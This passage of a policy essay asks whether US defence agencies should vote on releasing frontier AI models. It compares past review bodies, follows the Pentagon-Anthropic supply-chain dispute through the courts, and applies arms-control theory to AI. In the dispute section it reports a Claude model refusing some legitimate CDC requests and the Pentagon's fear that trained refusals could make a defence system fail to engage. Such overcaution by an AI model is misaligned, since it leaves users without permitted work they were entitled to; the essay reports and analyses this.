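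But it is uncertain how much of the reversal was due to evidence. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member who directed CIDRAP, complained to the NIH afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The NIH had funded the research and ran the board's office, so it had an interest in the result. Kawaoka gave a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the members had come to understand better how the work could help public health.

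The December plan also had a practical problem, because the government had no system for giving the full papers to those who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. The board said in March that creating one raised complex legal questions. Officials therefore had to choose between publishing everything and withholding information that health workers might need. AI developers can start with a limited preview, an option the virologists lacked.

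The board also thought that reviewing a finished paper was much too late. By then the viruses existed in two laboratories, and the authors and reviewers knew how the teams had made them. On 29 March 2012 the government announced a policy to look for such risks while federally funded research was still under way. A panel that sees an AI model only at release has the same problem of reviewing too late.

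While the American board could only advise, the Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April. The Netherlands had therefore treated publishing research as an export of goods, much as the Commerce Department later did with Fable 5.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Foreign investment | H5N1 papers |
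|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Five civilian commissioners, or the President on appeal | The committee, or the President | The journals and authors, with pressure from the NIH |
| Defence agencies' part | Information, advice and appeal | Membership, often sharing the lead | Non-voting representatives |
| Effect of a defence objection | None until the President agreed | Forces an investigation, then may send the case to the President | None |
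| Time limit | None for an appeal | 45 days, another 45, sometimes 15 more, and 15 for the President | None |
| What the public learns | Very little | Yearly totals and the President's decisions | Votes and reasons on both sides |

The foreign-investment committee has the clearest deadlines, and it usually meets them. In 2025 it cleared 67% of cases in the first period, and cases that closed after an investigation took a median of 91 days. These figures leave out the days when Congress had failed to fund some or all of the members. Three such gaps between October 2025 and April 2026 suspended the deadlines for more than 120 days in total. During the longest, from February to April, only parts of the Department of Homeland Security lacked money, but the law still suspended every deadline. An AI panel made up of several departments could be delayed in the same way, even if the unfunded department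 had no concerns about the developer's model.

Civilian decision-makers differed most in how much they told the public. The foreign-investment committee must keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions. This protects companies' plans but makes cases hard to compare. The biosecurity board dealt with information that could conceivably have helped someone start a pandemic, and heard secret evidence about it, yet it published its votes and a fair summary of the minority's case. Officials could publish the same for a decision on an AI model without releasing the questions in the NSA's classified benchmark.

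A civilian body with too little expertise may end up following its advisers. The Defence Department writes the first draft of many conditions on foreign investment because it knows technical details, such as which valve goes into which submarine, and a Treasury official may struggle to challenge them. The 2008 order addresses this by requiring the department to explain the risk in writing to colleagues who can reject its conditions. The Treasury has also hired its own scientists and engineers for a research office it set up in 2025.

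The June order on AI reverses these roles. The NSA's director decides after consulting civilian officials, and the order gives those officials no way to appeal to the President. The 1946 Act let Army officers appeal to him, even though Congress had just taken control of the bomb from them.

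## Arguments for and against giving defence agencies a vote

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models get a closer review, but nobody at the Defence Department votes on whether to release them to the public.

The argument for a vote is that nobody can judge some dangerous capabilities without classified knowledge, defence agencies have that knowledge, and a panel can ignore an agency that only gives advice. The argument against is that the Defence Department buys and uses AI models and is fighting one of their developers in court. Those interests can bias its judgement, and secrecy would stop outsiders from noticing the bias.

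### Whether judging a model takes classified knowledge

A panel needs to know what a model can do and how much that matters. Civilian testers can often establish what a model can do. In April and May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without giving the armed forces a vote. It found that the model could sometimes carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test didn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded bank.

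The second question is harder to answer without classified information. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common make of router. The danger depends partly on whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about the flaw and which power stations use the router. The NSA might know that Russian hackers have been looking for a way into that router. A civilian tester without that information would give the model the same score whether or not they had been.

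Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear warhead can require classified knowledge, because the tester has to know the right answer to grade the reply, and much of that answer is secret by law. Assessing biological risks depends less on classified knowledge. The advisory board that reviewed the H5N1 papers received a secret briefing, but its members argued mostly about the ferret experiments and the mutations.

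The first premise is therefore true of nuclear weapons, partly true of cyberattacks and weak for most of biology. It supports giving defence agencies a role on some questions, but not a vote on every model.

### Who has the knowledge

The best-informed agency on nuclear weapons is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Energy Department rather than the Defence Department. It designs and maintains American warheads, and has worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. If a panel needs a voting member who understands warheads, the Energy Department has a better claim to the vote than the Defence Department.

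The NSA has a much stronger claim on cyberattacks, because it breaks into foreign networks and protects classified American ones. But signals intelligence doesn't have to be a defence agency's job. The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the Foreign Secretary, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises the public and works with civilian departments. Britain can therefore use much of the same kind of knowledge without involving its defence ministry.

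Germany's National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs and which includes the defence minister, created the country's new AI institute. Ministers responsible for security can therefore help found a testing body without giving the armed forces a vote on each model it tests.

The NSA could also share its assessment with civilian panel members who hold security clearances. They could read it in a secure room and then vote themselves. The committee on foreign investment already uses the Director of National Intelligence's threat analyses in much the same way. The second premise therefore supports requiring the NSA to share what it knows, which it can do without having a vote.

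### Whether a panel would ignore advice

A panel can ignore advice. Its members might approve a launch because the company is popular, or because they don't understand a technical warning. If the warning is secret, the NSA can't object in public when the panel ignores it.

Advice from a defence agency usually carries weight even when it isn't binding. *Science* and *Nature* held back two papers because of a nonbinding recommendation, and Planet Labs stopped selling pictures of the Gulf after a government request. The Defence Secretary also sits in the cabinet and can speak to the President. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff got the hydrogen bomb programme they wanted, although they had no vote on the Atomic Energy Commission and a majority of its commissioners had opposed the programme.

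A vote also doesn't prevent an agency from being ignored. On the five-member panel imagined earlier, the other four members could outvote the NSA without explaining why. The NSA would be better protected if it could demand a written answer to its warning and appeal to the President. The Military Liaison Committee had such a right of appeal in 1946.

A better argument for a vote is that it would make an agency answer for its decisions. An adviser has good reason to warn too often, because it gets the blame if it misses a danger but not if a useful product comes out six months late. A voting member has to approve or refuse, and Congress can ask why. But whether the NSA advises or votes, the harm from a delay would fall on others, such as hospitals waiting for a model to check their software.

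### The contract dispute with Anthropic

The first argument against giving the Defence Department a vote is that it has other roles in its dealings with developers. In 2026 it was a buyer, user and legal opponent of the same developer.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for classified work. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

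The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the public version. Officials were allowed to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what officials typed and had no technical way to stop them from breaking the terms.

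In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its limits with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for his objections on surveillance and weapons. He thought AI had changed what surveillance could do in ways that existing law didn't address. For example, a model could combine millions of lawfully acquired phone location records into an account of each owner's life. His objection on weapons was mainly technical, because Anthropic didn't think Claude could kill reliably without human supervision. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

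On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had other suppliers and none of them would have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

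Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Defence Department and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company labelled a supply chain risk. He also forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That wording would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

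The formal papers followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. The department's Chief Information Officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The department argued that a private company shouldn't have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing incoming drones can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but the department's alarm was reasonable.

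It also worried that Claude would refuse orders at a bad moment. In the appeals court's majority opinion, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected. He noted that restrictions trained into Claude had already prevented it from doing tasks for government users. In one known case, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

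A military operation had added to the distrust. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it. Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use, but the department could still wonder what would have happened if he had objected.

In his memo of 2 March, Michael went further and wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later backed away from much of this. Anthropic can't change a model or switch it off after delivering it to the department, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use.

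The department still had a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy views into a future model. Testing is likely to find a refusal that happens every day, but much less likely to find one that appears only in a rare kind of battle. Testing has the same limit with models from OpenAI or Google, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, leaving only the complaint that it didn't trust Anthropic.

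Michael gave another reason on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", since contractors who build weapons need the same tools as the soldiers who use them. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in the court record, so he may have been describing how the department feared Anthropic would apply them.

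These are good reasons to buy from somebody else. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche put the general point well when he wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Even the judge who ruled against the government agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. The reasons for treating Anthropic as a security threat are less convincing, partly because of the department's own behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

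### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The judges were interpreting different statutes, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
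| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed words | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing before the penalty | Required | A later chance to object was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

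The San Francisco case depended partly on motive. An adversary who subverts a system intends harm, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic intended any. She noted that nobody at the department had recorded a supply chain concern during the earlier negotiations, and that Michael's memo repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press. Trump and Hegseth had also announced the punishment before officials wrote the formal justification. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment.

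Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao read the second statute more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in their view, a company "manipulates" a product by training it to refuse tasks, even with good intentions. They found that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused the contract term. They also accepted that Hegseth could break with the company completely because checking every system that used Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

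The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce the contract limits. Lin found that it couldn't do so by technical means on the Claude models the department was already using. Katsas wrote that the company was willing and able to enforce them through training. Both can be right if Lin was describing a model already in service and Katsas was describing the next version. The department's case is much stronger for the next version, though the department could also decline to install a version that failed its tests.

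Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it in the statute do. Otherwise, the government could threaten any contractor that applied a lawful restriction openly and in good faith. *National Law Review* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. On the majority's reading, the department could call that ability a supply chain risk.

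The majority's reading makes it awkward for a defence department to vote on an approval panel. Panels often want developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic had to strengthen a filter before the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. A defence department could sensibly want filters against criminals without wanting limits on what soldiers may do, but it would be voting on whether models refused enough while arguing in court that a supplier's trained refusals were a security risk.

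### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with earlier due process decisions, and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation.

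Seventeen former officials from both parties' administrations supported the request and called the designation "pretextual" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They said the department had never explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how such surveillance could be lawful. This criticism is fair, though a buyer may reasonably want to keep an option open without planning to use it.

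On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing because it thought the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by late November.

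For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider restrictions stands.

### The NSA and Mythos

In April, while one part of the department was removing Claude, Axios reported that the NSA had Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos Preview, despite the blacklisting, and that other parts of the department were using it too. The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist* repeats the report but notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify it.

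A later Financial Times report, summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, said that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt it. It was unclear whether the model had been used in live attacks. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

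The department's later statements don't make clear whether the NSA still uses the models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which would normally include the NSA. But when CNBC asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, Michael said only that it wasn't being used for war, supply chain work or the tasks Anthropic refused, which doesn't rule out its use by a team looking for software flaws.

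Officials can explain the inconsistency. Michael had said in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it could find and repair flaws, and that the whole government was dealing with it. An agency might also accept a risk in an isolated laboratory that it wouldn't accept in a missile battery. Lin, however, thought that seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

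### How these interests could bend a vote

The first premise of the argument against giving defence agencies a vote is plainly true. The second is harder to prove, because the Defence Department has never voted on the release of a frontier model. Its interests could also conflict with each other.

As a litigant, the department might vote against a company to punish it. Lin's findings suggest this is a real risk, although the appeals court disagreed with her about the motive. As a buyer, the department might favour developers that accept its terms, or hint to a developer in the middle of contract talks that a more generous offer would make approval easier.

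As a user, the NSA might want to keep a model to itself. TechSpot reported that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Each repair makes the software's users safer, but some repairs may also close a route that the NSA was using into a foreign network. The agency could therefore sincerely believe that a wider release was dangerous while also benefiting from the delay, and its vote would not show which reason had mattered more.

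Individual officials also combine these roles. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk memo that officials used to justify its exclusion, and now leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on reports of AI failures. He may do that job fairly, but an Anthropic engineer might hesitate to report an embarrassing fault knowing that Michael would read about it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

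The United States has long dealt with one version of the NSA's conflict. When a government agency discovers a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, it can report the flaw to the manufacturer for repair, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome), and the agencies that exploit flaws take part.

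The White House published the current rules in November 2017. A White House official chairs the review board. Its members include the Departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA also runs the secretariat, which circulates cases and keeps records.

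Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a Cisco router on 1 June. The process then works roughly like this:

1. The team reports the flaw to the secretariat as soon as it can and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If the Commerce Department thinks that too many American companies use the router, it objects.
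4. Experts from both sides have seven business days to look for a compromise, such as telling Cisco after a short delay.
5. If they fail, the board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can take the dispute higher in the White House.
6. If the board chooses disclosure, officials try to tell Cisco within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again within a year.

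The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how disclosure or a later leak would affect companies and allies. Its members therefore discuss the NSA's interest in hacking openly, and officials whose job is to protect hospitals and banks can argue against it.

The published results are fairly encouraging but limited. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The government's first public figures for the broader process show that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but not how many it kept. Outsiders can't judge the board's decisions from a high percentage, because one secret flaw in Windows can be worth more to a spy than fifty flaws in obscure programs.

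The best-known failure involved such a flaw. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a weakness in Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for several years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published EternalBlue in April, and in May other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA had valued the tool for intelligence work and underestimated the danger of losing it.

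The process also has gaps. An agency can withhold a flaw from review if an agreement with a supplier or foreign partner forbids sharing the details. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone but didn't buy the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process shows that the government can manage a conflict of interest without removing the conflicted agency, but the evidence needed to judge whether the NSA's vote does harm is secret. An approval panel would also face larger decisions. The equities board considers one software flaw at a time and can change its decision the next year. A frontier model might find thousands of flaws, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published.

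### Remedies and their limits

**A civilian chair** would address the fear that the NSA might control the panel. The equities process has one, while the June order leaves the determination to the NSA's director. The chair could set the agenda, make the agency answer questions and decide when to hold a vote. But a chair without technical staff will depend on the NSA's account of the danger. A civilian can also share the department's bias. In the Anthropic dispute, the President announced his order before Hegseth announced his, and a chair who worked for the President would have struggled to side with the company.

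**Recusal** means that a member with a conflict of interest sits out the case. The Defence Department could give up its vote on any developer it was fighting in court, and the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence could explain the secret evidence instead. Extending the rule to the department's suppliers would be impractical, because it buys from most leading American developers and would rarely be able to vote. If the rule covers only lawsuits, a developer could sue the department to block a vote it expected to be unfavourable.

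The NSA could instead let only its defensive experts vote. A presidential review group proposed in 2013 that the government move the agency's defensive arm into a separate organisation. But in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive staff, because knowing how attacks work helps people stop them. Both sides also answer to the same director, so any separation within the agency would be fairly weak.

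**Written reasons** make it harder to hide a grudge behind a security claim. A member who wanted to delay a model would have to name the danger, the evidence and the mildest measure that would deal with it. Hegseth had a similar duty under one of his statutes, which required him to find in writing that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available. He did so, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures he had considered. Written reasons are of little use if nobody has the power to reject bad ones. Officials can also write them after making the decision, as they did in Hegseth's case.

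A panel could publish a short version of the security assessment and keep the secret details in an annex for cleared members of Congress. This would partly address the third premise, that secrecy hides the effect of bias. But public readers could not tell from a phrase such as "unacceptable risk to critical infrastructure" whether the assessment behind it was careful or invented.

**Deadlines** would stop a defence agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. Under the equities process an agency has five business days to object, and an exporter of encryption can often ship after 30 days without a reply. A deadline works less well when reviewers are still finding out what a model can do. They may refuse on the last day to be safe, or let a dangerous model through because nobody finished the tests.

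Meeting deadlines also requires staff, which the Defence Department has struggled to provide for its own AI oversight. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still lacked a charter, according to Military Times.

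Officials told the investigators that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. It had put the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which includes the division, under Michael. The department accepted recommendations to deal with the staffing problem and write a charter.

These findings concern the approval of AI for the department's own use and don't measure the skill of the NSA's testers, who work in a different organisation. They do suggest that Congress shouldn't assume the department will have the staff for a new reviewing job. The division was short of staff while the department was trying to speed up its use of AI, and some of the department's components told the investigators that they had run into problems while the council wasn't meeting.

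Court review lets a developer appeal to somebody outside the government. Lin could examine Michael's emails, compare them with his memo and ask why he had called a company hostile one day and been close to a deal with it two days later. No internal committee did anything like that. But judges often defer to the government on national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the blacklisting because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

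Courts are also slow. Anthropic sued on 9 March and got its main rulings in August and September, with a possible rehearing still to come. A developer can survive losing a defence contract for six months, and Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public in November. But a model that launches six months late may be out of date. A panel's statute could require a judge to rule within two weeks, but that would leave the judge very little time to understand secret technical evidence.

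These remedies work better for an adviser than for a voting member. If the NSA only advises, a civilian chair can discount a warning that seems to serve the agency's interests, and the agency can appeal if the chair gets it wrong. Giving the NSA a vote would let those interests affect the result before anyone had examined them, and its vote could settle a close case. The case for a vote depends on the agency's knowledge, which it can share without voting. The NSA deserves early access to models, a written answer to its warnings and a quick appeal to the President, but the arguments so far don't justify a vote.

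## Whether domestic review helps or hinders arms control

A government that reviews AI models at home learns how to test them, a skill it would need to police an agreement with a rival. It also learns what the models can do for its own forces, which may make it less willing to agree. Which effect is larger depends partly on why rivals so rarely accept limits on any weapon.

### Why rivals seldom agree

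The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, most of it not limited by any agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because two rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race.

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, since a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see things unrelated to cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Often no level of inspection reveals enough to catch a cheat without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or arm.

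They set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, the first state keeps to a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is what it gives up by trying. The left side is the reward a cheat could lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

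In an example with invented numbers, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, as with a slow weapon, cheating is worth 8, and the deal holds as long as the other side would detect at least a third of such efforts. If the chance is 20%, as with a fast weapon, cheating is worth 18, and detection has to reach 87.5%. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% of efforts would also reveal the inspected country's defences, the two states can limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

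Coe and Vaynman find that states in three periods resisted inspections that could help their adversaries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers had most success limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They accepted inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after both came to believe that the inspections would reveal little.

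These cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the pattern is hard to dismiss. But the evidence is largely what officials thought or wrote at the time, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons may cite the risk of spying because it is a more acceptable objection.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues, more pessimistically, that meaningful arms control is impossible however good the inspectors are, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that a state with hostile aims will still keep to a limit if the other side is sure to catch it cheating. The Soviet Union was dissatisfied with the existing order, yet it signed several arms control agreements.

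### Applying this to AI

Most weapons have civilian counterparts, yet states have managed to limit rockets, aircraft and warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use makes arms control harder through its effect on information. The difficulty depends mostly on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close inspection reveals a lot of other information.

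AI is hard to inspect for arms control because its peaceful and hostile uses are difficult to tell apart, and checking them would expose secrets. A satellite can count destroyers, but the same model file can be used to check a hospital's router for flaws or to break into it. An inspector would have to read what people had asked the model to do to know which use it was put to. The same data centre may serve a bank, a drug company and an army, so an inspector looking for attacks would also see the bank's secrets and the army's plans.

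Cheating would also be quick. A cyber unit that has promised to use a model only for defence can switch to using it for attack in an afternoon, without building a factory. In the formula, λ is therefore high, so detection has to be nearly certain, which requires access that no general staff would grant.

The outlook varies with what the two sides agree to limit, though.

| Possible limit | What the rival would need to see | What else it might learn |
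|---|---|---|
| No publishing of weights above a set ability | Public download sites | Almost nothing |
| A ceiling on the size of training runs | Power use and chips at large data centres | Companies' methods, and any military work in the same building |
| Agreed tests before release | The tests and their results | Which attacks the model can carry out |
| No AI attacks on hospitals | Intrusions into its own hospitals | Little, but an accusation may reveal how it traced them |
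| A human decision before major military operations | Command systems in use | War plans |

The ban on publishing weights would be the easiest to check. A state can't publish a model secretly, and its rival can download and test it the same day. A release panel would be the natural body to enforce such a ban at home. But the ban would still let each side's forces use whatever their own companies had built, so it would work more like a joint export control than arms control.

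A ceiling on training would be harder to verify. Large data centres are visible from the air and use a lot of power, but a satellite can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could read meters and count chips without seeing any code. A determined cheat might split the work among smaller sites, and inspectors would then have to visit more buildings, including some the armed forces use.

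Even if states agreed on tests, one could submit a weak model and use a strong one. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint from a model's weights, a short string that changes if any of the weights do. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the model in service is the one they tested, without taking a copy. They would need to trust the equipment that computes the fingerprint. Technical tools like this can reduce how much an inspection exposes, but they don't help inspectors find a second model at a site they don't know about.

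### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about limits of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent arranged to meet China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. Bessent wanted to discuss shared risks and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models, according to a Chinese summary of an Axios report in ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

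President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed, and the two governments described its results in very similar terms. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), listed a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), listed the same two items. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". Neither account mentioned military forces or included a commitment to share test results.

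The leaders' remarks were further apart. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke of a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Bessent and He lead the American and Chinese sides, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A senior American official thought Bessent a sensible choice because he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, handle most business with China. The Treasury also helped to design the review framework under the June order, so it should know something about testing. But neither the State Department, which has primary responsibility for arms control negotiations, nor any defence agency leads the American side. This arrangement suits talks about accidents but would not suit talks about what Cyber Command may do.

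It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI, but udn gave 27 November as the date of the next formal dialogue. Neither government had publicly confirmed the session by early December, and they may have held it quietly or postponed it.

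Only Bessent reported the most striking result of the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, both states have accepted a limit on their own forces, which is the closest thing to arms control in the events covered here.

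The US-China agreement on human control of military AI has few details so far. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. It also describes a narrower pledge from November 2024, when President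 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this limit would be very hard to verify, because from outside, a missile that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer launched. States would also be tempted to cheat, since human approval slows decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. The limit may still be worth having, since neither president wants a machine to start a war for him, and a state needs less monitoring when it has its own reasons to comply.

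### Caution about sharing information

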